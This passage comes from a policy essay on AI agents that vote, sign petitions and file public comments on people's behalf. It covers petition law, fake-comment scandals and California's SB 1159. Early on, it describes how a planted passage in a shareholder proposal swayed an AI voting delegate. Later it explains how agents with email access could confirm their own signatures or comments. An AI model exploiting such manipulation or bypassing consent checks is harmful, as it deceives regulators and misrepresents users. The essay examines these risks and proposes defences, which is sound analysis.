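The imitation of ISS was harder to sway, perhaps because its instructions were more specific. But Hall still changed its answer on a proposal about Disney's diversity programmes by adding a passage that presented the subject as a priority for large investors. Hall admits that such a passage would look out of place in a real proposal, and that models often recognise attempts to manipulate them. The tests show that manipulation is possible, but not how often it would work, and newer models may resist it better. The results do count against Fulay and colleagues' description of AI representatives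 as "incorruptible".

The prediction errors in the earlier trials might partly cancel out, but someone who manipulates a text chooses which way the votes move. The people who write shareholder proposals and ballot measures want them to pass, so the delegate often gets its main information from an interested party. Human voters also fall for misleading wording, but they don't all fall for the same sentence. A passage that sways one copy of a model may sway every delegate that runs on it. Hall imagines three AI systems controlling 80% of shareholder votes. Campaigners could then test their wording on three models instead of having to persuade millions of investors.

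ExxonMobil's programme is immune to this kind of manipulation because its votes depend only on the board's recommendation, not on a proposal's wording. A standing instruction to support every public transport measure would be more vulnerable if an agent had to read each measure to decide whether it qualified. Asking the user to confirm the vote might not help much, since the agent would use the same false claims to explain its recommendation.

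Hall recommends that developers train agents to judge what a proposal would require and to discount claims about who supports it. He also wants software to warn users when a small change in wording would change the recommendation. A developer could test for this by giving the agent several neutral paraphrases of the same proposal. Until these defences are reliable, Hall would use AI as one adviser among several and would not let it vote unsupervised.

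## Signatures on petitions and nomination papers

Signing a petition might be a safer task for an AI agent than voting, since a single signature decides nothing, but the risk depends on the petition. Some petitions have legal force. Once enough voters sign, officials must put a measure or a candidate on the ballot, or remove a politician from office. Other petitions are only requests for attention from a government or parliament, which can refuse them.

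Voters in many US states can propose laws through initiative petitions, which have legal force. In Washington State, these petitions send a measure to the ballot or to the Legislature, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *Initiatives & Referenda in Washington State* (2025). California puts a proposed statute on the ballot if valid signatures reach 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, or 8% for a constitutional amendment.

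### Who may sign

Germany bans voting by representative and is nearly as strict about nominations. Independent candidates for the federal parliament and candidates from most small or new parties need signatures from at least 200 voters in their constituency. The Bundeswahlleiter's *BWG*, the German text of the Federal Elections Act, requires these voters to sign personally and by hand. A majority of them can later withdraw the nomination, but only through a declaration they also sign by hand. One Austrian state election law, published by JUSLINE, requires supporters of a nomination to appear before the local authority with photo identification.

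The Ohio Revised Code's *General rules for petitions and declarations of candidacy* forbid people to write any name but their own on a petition or to authorise anyone else to sign for them. A husband therefore can't sign for his wife even if she asks him to. Signatures must be in ink, and the person who collects them, called the circulator, must declare that they saw each one being written.

The only exception is for voters whose disability prevents them from signing. The Ohio Revised Code's *Attorney in fact may sign for disabled voter* lets such a voter appoint an adult resident of the state to sign at the voter's direction and in the voter's presence. The voter must first file a form with the local board of elections. An ordinary power of attorney is not enough, and the exception doesn't apply if the voter could sign with assistive technology.

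California is stricter in one respect. Signers must "personally affix" their signature, printed name and address (California's *Elections Code section 100*). If a voter can't write, someone else may fill in the name and address, but the voter must still make a signature or mark in front of a witness (California Secretary of State, *Questions to SOS*, 2025). Under the state's rules for checking petitions, a signature stamp also counts if it is witnessed and matches the voter's registration record (California Secretary of State, *Petition Processing, Signature Verification, Ballot Processing, and Ballot Counting*).

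An agent's user might argue that software is a tool, like a pen or a stamp, and not "another person." The argument is reasonable if the user has read the petition and told the agent to sign, although the rules on ink and witnesses would still be an obstacle. It fails if the agent signs based on a predicted preference, because the agent, unlike a pen, is then choosing which petitions to sign.

Britain is an exception, because the *Recall of MPs Act 2015* (2015) lets voters sign a petition to recall their member of parliament in person, by post or by proxy. A petition can open if the MP is convicted of certain offences or suspended for at least ten sitting days, and the MP loses the seat if 10% of the constituency's voters sign within six weeks. Voters need a reason to use a proxy, such as a disability or their job, but *The Recall of MPs Act 2015 (Recall Petition) Regulations 2016* (2016)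 let some of them appoint one indefinitely, for any future petition. A voter could therefore have a proxy in place before anyone knows which MP will face a petition or why. Supporters of AI proxies can fairly cite this to show that a signature with serious consequences need not be strictly personal. But the proxy is still a named person, and the arrangement is meant to help people who can't easily get to the signing place.

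A user who checks the agent's log afterwards may be too late to undo a mistake. Nobody can withdraw a signature from a British recall petition. In Ohio, signers can strike out their names only until the petition is filed. Users may also miss the opposite mistake, when officials reject a signature that should count. California, for example, doesn't require officials to tell voters about rejected signatures.

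### Electronic signatures

Two US courts reached different conclusions about electronic signatures within about a year, but neither decision helps an agent that acts on a prediction.

In 2010 Farley Anderson needed 1,000 registered voters to sign his nomination to run for governor of Utah without a party. County clerks apparently certified 1,055 signatures. More than 150 of the signatures he submitted were electronic, according to Dobner (2010), in *Utah Supreme Court*. The lieutenant governor refused to count the electronic ones, which left Anderson short of 1,000.

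In *Anderson v. Bell* (2010), the Utah Supreme Court ruled for Anderson, a candidate whose supporters had signed online. Utah law defined a signature as any name, mark or sign written with the intent to authenticate a document, and the court held that the signer's intent mattered more than the form. It was not persuaded that electronic signatures made fraud easier. Anderson's online supporters apparently had to enter the last four digits of their driving licence number, which people signing on paper do not. The state's interest was in ensuring that a candidate had enough support, and the court thought electronic signatures could show that just as well.

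The court declined to say whether the same applied to initiatives. A petition published by the ACLU of Utah (2011) soon brought a similar issue back to the court, so the ruling is a poor guide to Utah's current rules.

In California, Michael Ni read a marijuana legalisation initiative online and signed the petition by tracing his name on an iPhone. His county rejected the signature, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the rejection in *Ni v. Slocum* (2011), after the measure had qualified without him and lost at the polls. The court said that the legislature had never considered electronic signatures for petitions, and that the software removed the circulator, whose job is partly to guard against fraud. Ni had acted as his own circulator and apparently used the same signature to vouch for his own signing.

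Yet the majority rejected the county's complaint that tracing a name on a screen was not personal enough. Signing personally shows that the voter was involved, paid attention and confirmed their address. Ni had sought out the petition, reviewed it and followed the instructions, so in the majority's view he had done as much as someone with a pen. (A third judge agreed with the result but thought the words of the law plainly required a handwritten signature on the petition itself.)

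An AI proxy would fail the test that Ni passed, because its user may not know that the petition exists. Its signature would also be hard to defend in Utah, where a signature requires intent. The Utah court cited an earlier case in which a clerk's imprint of a judge's name counted as the judge's signature, and an agent that signs on instruction does something similar. A user who told an agent to "sign whatever I would support" could claim to have intended every signature in advance. But Anderson's signatures were meant to show that 1,000 voters supported his candidacy, and a voter who has never heard of him does not yet support it.

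### Forged signatures

The risk of forgery explains much of this strictness. In May 2022 Michigan's Bureau of Elections reported that 36 circulators had submitted at least 68,000 invalid signatures across ten sets of nomination papers. James Craig, a leading Republican candidate for governor, needed 15,000 signatures and had submitted 21,305, but the bureau found only 10,192 that appeared valid, and he lost his place on the primary ballot. The bureau had no reason to believe that the candidates knew about the fraud.

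Forgers working from old voter lists make mistakes that officials can find, such as out-of-date addresses, the names of dead voters and page after page in similar handwriting. An agent that signed without its user's approval would probably avoid these mistakes, because it would have the right name, the current address and perhaps a stored image of the user's real signature. Comparing a petition with the electoral roll can show that a voter exists and is eligible, but not that the voter decided to sign.

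In Ohio, signing someone else's name can bring a fine of $50 to $500, three to six months in prison, or both (Ohio Revised Code's *Section 3599.13*). Doing so with intent to deceive is a felony (Ohio Statutes' *False signatures*). Neither provision has an exception for a signer who correctly guessed that the other person would have agreed.

### Petitions that ask for attention

On the British parliament's petition site, the government responds in writing to petitions that get 10,000 signatures, and a committee of MPs considers those that reach 100,000 for debate. The UK Government and Parliament's *How petitions work* adds that petitions with 100,000 signatures are almost always debated. But petitions can't force a decision. One calling for a new general election gathered more than three million signatures and was debated, but PoliticsHome points out that no petition can trigger an election.

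Only British citizens and UK residents may sign a petition on the UK Parliament's site, once each. Signers declare that they qualify, give their name, email address and postcode, and click a link that the site emails them. The click shows that someone controls the inbox. An agent with access to its user's email could therefore sign and confirm within seconds.

The European Citizens' Initiative has stronger checks. Depending on the country, signers give either their address and date of birth or an identity document number, and national authorities verify the signatures, often by checking a sample. An agent that has booked its user's flights may well have the passport number, so even these checks would mostly confirm whose name the agent had used, rather than whether that person had chosen to sign. An initiative needs a million signatures from EU citizens, with a minimum number in at least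 seven member states. If it gets them, the European Commission must explain what it will do, but doesn't have to propose a law.

A wrong signature on one of these petitions does little harm by itself, since nobody loses a seat or a right. But if five million people in Britain had agents that signed on predicted preferences, a petition would need the predicted support of only 0.2% of them to get a government response, and 2% to be considered for debate. The committee would have to find another way to choose what deserves MPs' time.

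### What a threshold measures

The same thing would happen to petitions with legal force. Suppose a state has a million voters, all with AI agents, and a measure needs 100,000 signatures to reach the ballot. Each agent signs if it estimates a more than 50% chance that its user supports the measure. Any measure that a tenth of voters are predicted to support would then qualify, probably within hours of its publication.

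Two hypothetical measures show what the state would lose. One would keep libraries open later, which 400,000 people would quite like, but only 5% of them would bother to sign. The other would clean up polluted wells. It has 150,000 supporters, but many of them drink the water, and 70% would sign. In this example, the agents' predictions are also perfect.

| Measure | Supporters | Signatures if people sign | Signatures if agents sign |
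|---|---|---|---|
| Longer library hours | 400,000 | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Cleaner wells | 150,000 | 105,000 | 150,000 |

When people sign for themselves, only the wells measure qualifies. The number of signatures depends on how many people agree and how many of them care enough to sign. When agents sign, the number depends only on how many people agree, so the library measure gets far more signatures than the wells measure.

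Raising the threshold wouldn't fix this. At 200,000 signatures, the library measure would still qualify but the wells measure would not, even though its supporters have the most at stake. If the threshold stayed at 100,000, both would qualify, along with perhaps hundreds of others. Voters would then have more reason to let their agents vote on the long ballot too.

British recall petitions would be especially exposed to signing by agents, because they need signatures from only 10% of eligible voters, and that many people can easily dislike their MP. In a constituency with 70,000 eligible voters, a recall needs 7,000 signatures. If 42,000 people voted and 55% of them chose another candidate, then 23,100 people voted against the MP. Agents signing for only a third of them would produce 7,700 signatures.

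Real predictions would add errors. If agents give 200,000 users a 51% chance of supporting a measure, all 200,000 sign, even though about 98,000 of them don't support it. If the chance is 49%, nobody signs, and about 98,000 supporters go uncounted. A state could estimate support for a proposal to within about three percentage points by polling a random sample of 1,000 voters. That would be cheaper than running a million agents and probably more accurate, since the people polled would answer for themselves.

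### Paid signature gathering

Supporters of AI proxies can reply that signatures are already a poor gauge of how much people care. Signing takes a minute, and the hard part is paying or persuading enough people to collect signatures. A campaign with money can get a measure onto the ballot even if few people feel strongly about it, while a nurse who works nights may never meet anyone collecting signatures for a measure she cares about.

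In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not make it a crime to pay petition circulators, so states mostly rely on disclosure and registration. California's petitions include a notice not to sign without first seeing a sheet that lists the campaign's top funders (California Elections Code's *Section § 9020*). The Oregon Legislature's *Relating to election petitions* (2007) made paid circulators register with the state. Ohio Statutes' *Compensation regarding signature gathering activities* requires people paid to organise a statewide petition to file a statement first.

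*Section 3599.14* of the Ohio Revised Code (2006) makes it an offence to pay someone for signing a petition. A campaign may pay to have 300,000 people asked, but each of them can refuse. An AI proxy would remove that chance to refuse, even though the decision to sign is the one part of the process that campaigns aren't supposed to pay for. An AI company that gave users a discount for letting their agents sign petitions might break the same rule.

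Paid signature gathering is unfair, and that is a good reason to make it cheaper to ask people to sign. An agent could tell the nurse that a petition on hospital staffing is open, show her the text and who is funding the campaign, and sign for her if she agrees. Where the law accepted such signatures, a volunteer group could reach as many people as a rich one. Thresholds might have to rise because more people would hear about each petition, but every signature would come from someone who had agreed to sign that petition.

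Letting agents sign unasked would not take money out of the process either. Campaigns would no longer need circulators, but they could spend the savings on finding wording that sways the most popular models. Hall found wording that swayed his own delegate.

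## Public comments filed in other people's names

A petition needs a certain number of names, whereas a US agency must consider what people write in their comments on a proposed regulation, and one letter can matter more than a million others. Officials still notice how many comments arrive, and campaigns have exploited this by filing comments in the names of people who never wrote them. Most known cases look like fraud. An AI agent that commented for a willing user would avoid the worst problems, but some would remain.

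### Notice and comment

Congress introduced notice and comment in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Many other developed countries consult selected groups about new regulations and don't usually ask the whole public about a complete draft, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151*.

When an agency publishes a proposed rule, it opens a docket, a public file that is usually online at Regulations.gov. "Interested persons" can then submit written data, views or arguments, and the agency must consider everything relevant, as explained in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Companies, trade unions and people too young to vote can all comment. If the agency ignores a serious objection, a court may overturn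 the rule.

Commenting is much easier to delegate than voting. Lawyers and trade associations often comment for their clients and members. When a California state agency holds no public hearing on a regulation, it must accept written comments from any interested person "or his or her duly authorized representative", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). A bus drivers' union can therefore tell a regulator about its members' night shifts without asking each driver to write. But the union writes in its own name, so the regulator knows who wrote the comment.

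The 1946 Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine (2026), two former federal officials who read and answered public comments, warn in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that a large total can hide the few comments with useful information. One bus driver's account of how a rule would affect the night timetable may give the agency a reason to change the rule, while ten thousand copies of "I oppose this rule" add very little to the first.

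The Federalist Society describes a "major disconnect" between the public, who tend to treat commenting as a vote, and regulators, who value comments only for technical information. An essay for the Center for Progressive Reform argues that agencies should take the public's views and preferences more seriously. That seems right for rules that depend partly on value judgments, such as how much extra people should pay for cleaner air. But people who comment aren't a representative sample, so even a count of only genuine comments would be a poor guide to what the public thinks.

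The growing volume of comments has also made counting them more tempting. According to Marcum and Paine, Regulations.gov published about 46,000 comments a year on proposed rules between 2000 and 2007, and 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. A few dockets with organised campaigns account for much of the growth.

### The 2017 net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

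About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal that the broadband industry paid for. According to the Attorney General's report, quoted in Common Dreams (2021), the $4.2 million campaign ran through Broadband for America, a non-profit organisation whose members include AT&T, Comcast and Charter. The industry hired lead generators, firms that normally collect the contact details of possible customers, for roughly 50 cents per comment. They were supposed to attract people to their websites with gift cards and prize draws and ask them to join the campaign. Nearly all of these firms made up the responses instead, so hardly any of the people named had agreed to comment.

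One comment in favour of repeal carried the name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier, according to beSpacific's *Fake Comments*.

Fake comments also came from the side that supported net neutrality. A single college student in California submitted about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, using software to invent the commenters. Most of the comments in the docket came from that student and a few marketing firms, so counting them would have been a poor way to measure public opinion.

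Law&Crime reported that the Attorney General's office had "serious concerns" about the broadband companies but did not find that they had broken New York law. The office had no evidence that the companies knew directly of the fraud. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reported that three lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million. In May 2023 three more, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, settled for $615,000. The six settlements totaled about $5 million, only a little more than the campaign had cost.

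The companies that paid for the campaign had only the lead generators' word that people had agreed to take part. An agency that received comments from AI agents would be in a similar position. An agent's log might show that its user gave it general permission to comment, but the log would come from the same product that filed the comment.

The fake comments may not have changed the result, since the FCC voted three to two for repeal along party lines. But the investigation found that many of the comments gave the commission "cover" for its decision.

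Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, argued in 2021 that the fraud came to light because it was relatively crude, and that AI could produce genuine-seeming comments in huge numbers. (This is the same Bruce Schneier who later imagined AI proxies that vote.)

### The South Coast vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules on gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules would have set targets for electric heat pumps to make up 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and charged manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district expected the rules to save about 2,500 lives. The board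 rejected them seven to five.

Before the vote, the district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, though most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The Los Angeles Times obtained records showing that the emails came through CiviClick, which calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. Klink, who is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign. Government Technology reprinted the newspaper's story as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

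CiviClick says real people responded to a large appeal. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had used its database of advocates to contact more than half a million people in the region. By those figures, about one in 25 sent an email.

Despite its headline, the reprint doesn't make clear whether or how CiviClick used AI. Clevinger has since denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that clients can use it to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer, a campaigner at the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. Whether AI was used makes little difference to the people whose names appeared on the emails, because a letter sent in someone's name without their agreement is equally false whether a person or a program wrote it.

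District staff found some of the emails disturbing. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that the agency had written. Several came from the same CiviClick address but carried different people's names. The shared address is weak evidence of fraud, because a platform might send all its users' messages that way. The email thanking Nastri suggests that whoever sent it had not read it carefully.

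### Five replies from 172 people

Staff asked 172 people named on the emails whether they had sent them. Only five answered. Two confirmed that they had, and three had no knowledge of the emails. The district said five responses were too few to draw a definitive conclusion.

The 60% rate among the five replies can't be applied to all 20,000 letters. Even if the five had been a random sample of everyone named, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because people who discover a letter they never wrote have more reason to reply than people who remember sending one. On the other hand, nobody can reply from an email address that doesn't exist. Of the 172 letters, anywhere from 3 to 170 could have been false.

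The three denials are more useful for estimating a minimum number of false letters, provided those people remembered correctly and hadn't, for example, clicked "send" on a campaign page and forgotten about it. If staff chose the 172 at random and only 70 of the 20,000 letters were false, the sample would include three or more false letters only about one time in forty. So the true number was probably higher than 70, but the replies can't show whether it was nearer 100 or 15,000. To get 100 replies at the same response rate, staff would have had to contact about 3,400 people, and those who replied might still have differed from those who didn't.

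Supporters of a new law made stronger claims than this evidence supports. The committee analysis quotes a coalition of local government associations, which wrote that "many" people had denied knowing about the emails, and the senator who proposed the law, who described all 20,000 as AI-generated.

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But board members also had other reasons to vote no. The top federal prosecutor in the region had threatened to go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Klink said that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the board meeting were worried about costs. Two members could have reversed the result by changing sides, so even a small influence might have been enough, but nobody has shown that the emails changed a vote.

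### Complaints elsewhere

Air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area also received emails against proposed rules, sent through Speak4, a firm that advertises its use of AI. According to Takemura, ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the emails, and one of them, quoted in the committee analysis, said the email was forged.

In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails that supported a gas pipeline and seemed to come from constituents. They learned that the constituents had not sent the emails and knew nothing about them. CiviClick had been involved in that campaign too. An agency could make the same check by automatically replying to every comment it receives.

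Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast emails. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the dispute, after the district's March 2026 board meeting. The district was considering a secure portal for comments and what Nastri called a "more aggressive" way of checking them.

### Four faults

Four different things can be wrong with a comment, and the scandals tend to mix them together.

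| Fault | Example | If an honest agent predicts a willing user's view |
|---|---|---|
| False name | The California student invented millions of commenters | Disappears |
| No consent | Lead generators used the names of people they had never asked | Remains in part, because the user gave general permission but doesn't know about this comment |
| Consent to the view but not the text | A supporter clicks "oppose" and a platform writes the letter | Remains, and the user hasn't agreed to the view either |
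| Invented personal experience | A letter describes an asthma attack that never happened | Avoidable, if the agent uses only facts it has from the user |

False names do harm when one person uses them to pose as many people. A pen name on an accurate comment does little damage, and Californians may speak at local government meetings under an alias.

Filing a comment in a real person's name without their consent wrongs them. Dockets are public, so an employer or neighbour may read the comment and hold it against them.

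The mildest of the four faults is that the person agrees with the letter but did not write it. Charities have long sent supporters ready-made letters to sign, and few people mind as long as they can read the letter first. It becomes a fault when the letter is sent without the supporter ever seeing it.

Invented experiences damage the agency's decision the most. If fifty comments falsely describe drivers falling asleep at the wheel, a regulator may write a stricter rule for a problem that doesn't exist. Unlike mistaken votes, false stories don't cancel out. A comment can also have this fault without the others, because a real driver may willingly sign a made-up story.

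### A comment from an honest agent

Suppose a bus driver has told his agent to comment on anything that affects his work. A regulator proposes a compulsory half-hour break after four hours of driving. The agent has a record of his night route and of his complaint in March about being tired. It predicts that he would support the rule and files a comment in his name while he is asleep.

The agent has the driver's permission to comment under his real name, but he may oppose the rule the comment supports, perhaps because a longer break would get him home half an hour later. The comment would then put an opinion he doesn't hold on a public website under his name, where his manager and the other drivers can find it, whereas a wrong vote in a secret ballot would stay secret. He would also have to answer for any false statement in the comment, as people generally do for what others file on their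 behalf.

The agent also has to decide how much to write. It could say only that the driver works at night, has felt tired and would probably support the rule. That would be honest, but the regulator would learn little beyond a guess at one man's opinion. A useful comment would explain where drivers can rest at three in the morning, or what happens to the break when a bus runs late. If he has never told the agent these things, it would have to make them up.

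The agent could remove the deception by stating in the comment that it had predicted the driver's opinion and that he hadn't read the text. The regulator would then have little reason to give the comment any weight, since a survey of drivers would measure their opinions better. If thousands of agents on the same model worded their comments alike, as agents on Habermolt did, the comments could also look like a form-letter campaign, even though nobody had organised one.

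The agent can avoid all of these problems by waiting until morning. It can then tell the driver about the rule, ask him what a night shift is like, write a draft from his answers and file it once he has read and approved it. US agencies commonly accept comments for 30 to 60 days, so the agent rarely has a good reason to file before he wakes up.

### California's SB 1159

State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 on 18 February 2026, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its story about the South Coast emails. No legislator voted against it at any stage, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September, and like most California laws it should take effect on 1 January.

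GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the final text, which does three main things.

1. It excludes AI systems and autonomous agents from terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in the state's laws on public records, open meetings, regulations, environmental review and coastal planning.
2. It forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a natural person "submitted information to" a government agency or otherwise dealt with one.
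3. It lets people use AI agents to facilitate their "own engagement" with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a human.

*California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the law makes clear that comments at local meetings must come from "real people, not AI bots". The Assembly committee was less sure of the law's effect, noting in its analysis that no government agency treats AI systems as people anyway.

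A bus driver who approves his agent's draft is clearly within the exception for a person's own engagement. If the agent files the comment while he sleeps, he has arguably not engaged with the regulator. The ban might also apply, because the comment implies that he submitted it. But the ban covers only people who act "knowingly", and he doesn't know about this comment. A company that designed its agent to file comments this way would have a weaker excuse. The agent also could not easily qualify as his "duly authorized representative", because the law excludes AI from all similar terms for those who may deal with an agency. If it commented on every open docket, it would also exceed ordinary human participation.

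The ban covers false comments only if someone used AI to make the false claim. If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not have covered the letters that three people disowned, though older laws against fraud or impersonation might. The new section also sets no penalty of its own.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They argued that officials could not tell whether a comment came from a human without questioning the sender, which would intrude on people's privacy and discourage them from taking part. The First Amendment Coalition also feared that an agency could ignore someone's request or comment by declaring them an AI. The committee responded by adding the exception for people's own use of AI, but did not solve the problem of how to detect AI comments.

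Agencies may check for AI with tools that another California law requires AI companies to provide. The committee described that requirement as covering images, audio and video, so a tool that met it might be useless for written comments. Even a perfect AI detector would not show whether a comment was forged. It would flag a letter that a disabled woman had dictated to a chatbot and miss one that a marketing firm had forged without AI.

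### Federal remedies

In June 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States adopted a nonbinding recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. It advises agencies to use software that groups identical comments, and encourages campaigns to file one comment with many signatures. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021), the recommendation also covers tools such as reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell humans from bots, and protection for people whose names have been misused. It also encourages agencies to tell the public which kinds of comments would help them most.

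A single comment with many signatures is probably the best of these ideas. The agency reads the argument once, and each signer can see the exact text. Grouping identical comments saves staff time but doesn't reveal whether anyone consented, and AI makes it easy to word every letter differently. A test that blocks bots might have slowed the California student, but it could also stop an agent from filing a comment its user approved.

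While ACUS was drafting its recommendation, the advocacy group Free Press warned against treating genuine mass comments like fraudulent ones. The warning is fair because someone who signs a charity's letter has read and agreed to it, even if the regulator learns nothing new.

Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the docket's total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a land management docket, where the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had also cited 500,000 comments on proposed changes to federal grants, though that docket held only about 164,000 published ones.

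The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September. Six days later it reworded the description of the total to make clear that it includes unpublished comments. It did not correct the old totals. An order about maintaining one Airbus model still showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that someone had inflated this figure, but could think of no other explanation. They found that some large gaps have an innocent cause, because the Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones.

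The fix makes comment totals harder to fake, but it doesn't show whether the people named on comments agreed to them. ACUS returned to the wider subject in October 2026, when it asked the public how agencies should process comments.

Agencies could check consent more directly by writing to everyone named on a comment and asking them to confirm it. This would have caught the comment filed in the dead man's name, and probably most of the lead generators' fakes. It works less well against an AI agent that can read its user's email, because the agent could confirm its own comment, just as it could confirm a signature on the British parliament's petition site. Companies could prevent this by making their agents pass confirmation requests on to the user.

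### Help for people who cannot write a comment alone

Extra checks can also put off honest commenters. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the planner Kelly Hickler says online commenting lets more people take part, including carers, shift workers and people with disabilities. Fear of a personal data leak could discourage some of them, so Hickler suggests asking for something small, such as a postcode. The Sierra Club's Plummer worries about a "race to the bottom", in which AI comments make all comments less credible and the safeguards then discourage real people.

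AI can also make commenting far easier. Hannah and Paul George, a couple in Kent, England, estimated they had spent hundreds of hours opposing the conversion of a local building into a mosque. They then designed Objector, an AI service that reads a planning application, ranks possible grounds for objection and writes the letter. Developers already pay professionals to argue their side, so such a tool arguably reduces their advantage over neighbours. Its users have decided to object before the software writes anything, and if they read the letter, none of the four faults need arise.

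Honest comments can still overwhelm a small office. At a Senate hearing on SB 1159 (transcript published by CalMatters), Cabaldon described a city of fewer than 10,000 people receiving 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a meeting. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each of 30,000 comments would need about 83 hours. Cabaldon told Planning Magazine that the effort of commenting had helped officials judge what mattered to people, and that AI could eliminate that effort. The same is true of petition signatures. But effort is an unfair measure, because a page that takes one person ten minutes to write can take another a whole weekend.

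Predicted comments would add to the volume but do little for the people who most need help. A woman who uses a wheelchair and finds writing difficult may know which kerb in her street is too high. An agent can ask her, put her answer into clear English, read it back to her and send it once she approves. If it predicts her opinion instead, the city gets a letter in favour of accessible streets that doesn't mention the kerb. Requiring the person named to approve each comment would have stopped most of the fake comments at the FCC, and she could still take part, which she couldn't if a human had to write every comment.

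## What the cases share, and the arguments for and against AI proxies

An AI agent's guess at a bus driver's opinion of a rest-break rule is of almost no use to the regulator, but its guess at a fund investor's vote might improve on current practice. The answers to five questions explain most of this difference. The table lists those answers for each case, based on current rules or on the proposal's description.

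| Case | Does it bind others? | Does each person count equally? | Does it need the person's own judgement? | Can someone see and undo a mistake? | Does the person know in advance what will happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy in a public election | Yes | Yes | Yes by law in the Netherlands; France and Britain don't check | No, the ballot is secret | Yes under the Dutch rule; not always elsewhere |
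| Guardian's vote for someone who cannot decide | Yes | No, the guardian in effect gains a vote | Yes, so Germany and England forbid it | No | No |
| Jury verdict | Yes, above all the parties | Yes | Yes | Partly, on appeal | No, jurors must keep an open mind |
| Proxy voting in the US House | Yes | Yes | Yes | Easy to see, hard to undo | Yes, the member gave an exact instruction |
| Liquid democracy | Depends on the organisation | At first, but delegates collect votes | No | Usually, until voting closes | No, only who will decide |
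| ExxonMobil's standing instruction | Yes, other shareholders | No, votes follow shares | No | Yes, until the meeting | The rule, but not the questions |
| AI representatives for fund investors | Yes, other shareholders | No, votes follow money | No | Partly | No |
| Petition with legal force | Indirectly | Yes | Yes, a signature shows that someone cares | Rarely | Yes |
| Petition for attention | No | Yes | Yes, but little depends on it | Rarely, but the harm is small | Yes |
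| Public comment | No | No, reasons matter more than numbers | Yes, and often their own experience | Easy to see, harder to undo | Yes, if they approved the text |

People are allowed to hand over a whole decision mainly where votes are allocated by ownership, or where members can watch a delegate and overrule them. Public elections have neither feature. The user of an AI proxy also never knows in advance exactly what it will do, which matters most when its action binds strangers and nobody can correct it.

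### The case for AI proxies

The simplest proposal is in Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025). It would give every citizen a personal agent to vote on each bill, much like Hidalgo's augmented democracy, and Lavi sees this as a return to direct democracy. Combined with what Schneier and Sanders say in the AI Frontiers excerpt, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. Laws should reflect what all citizens want, and not only what the active ones want.
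2. Many citizens take no part because they lack the time.
3. Elections ask citizens about far too few questions.
4. Those who do vote are better off and more motivated than those who don't.
5. Citizens already let parties and representatives decide for them, so a proxy would be a small step.
6. Citizens should therefore be able to have AI proxies.

**AI proxies could widen participation.** The Fulcrum describes a hypothetical state that offers each resident a "CivicU", a clone built from their social media, tax returns and streaming accounts, which fills in their ballot. In this scenario, turnout rises to nearly 90%. But turnout is useful partly because it shows how many people thought an election was worth the effort of voting, and it would no longer show that if proxies voted for them. People also stay at home for reasons other than lack of time. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic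 Resilience* lists low trust in democratic processes as one, and a proxy that voted on behalf of someone who had stayed away in disgust would erase their protest.

Low and Duys reply that agents needn't replace anyone already at the meeting. The agents would speak for people who weren't invited because a larger meeting would have cost too much. This is a good reply for a tenants' committee about to approve a rent increase, but a weaker one for elections, where every eligible citizen can already vote.

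**Votes on more questions.** A popular idea can fail because of a small flaw in a ballot measure's wording, and its supporters may wait years for another chance. Proxies could vote on several versions. However, voting separately on every question can produce a set of decisions that nobody wants. Suppose a city can't both cut taxes and run more buses without borrowing, and three voters have perfectly accurate proxies.

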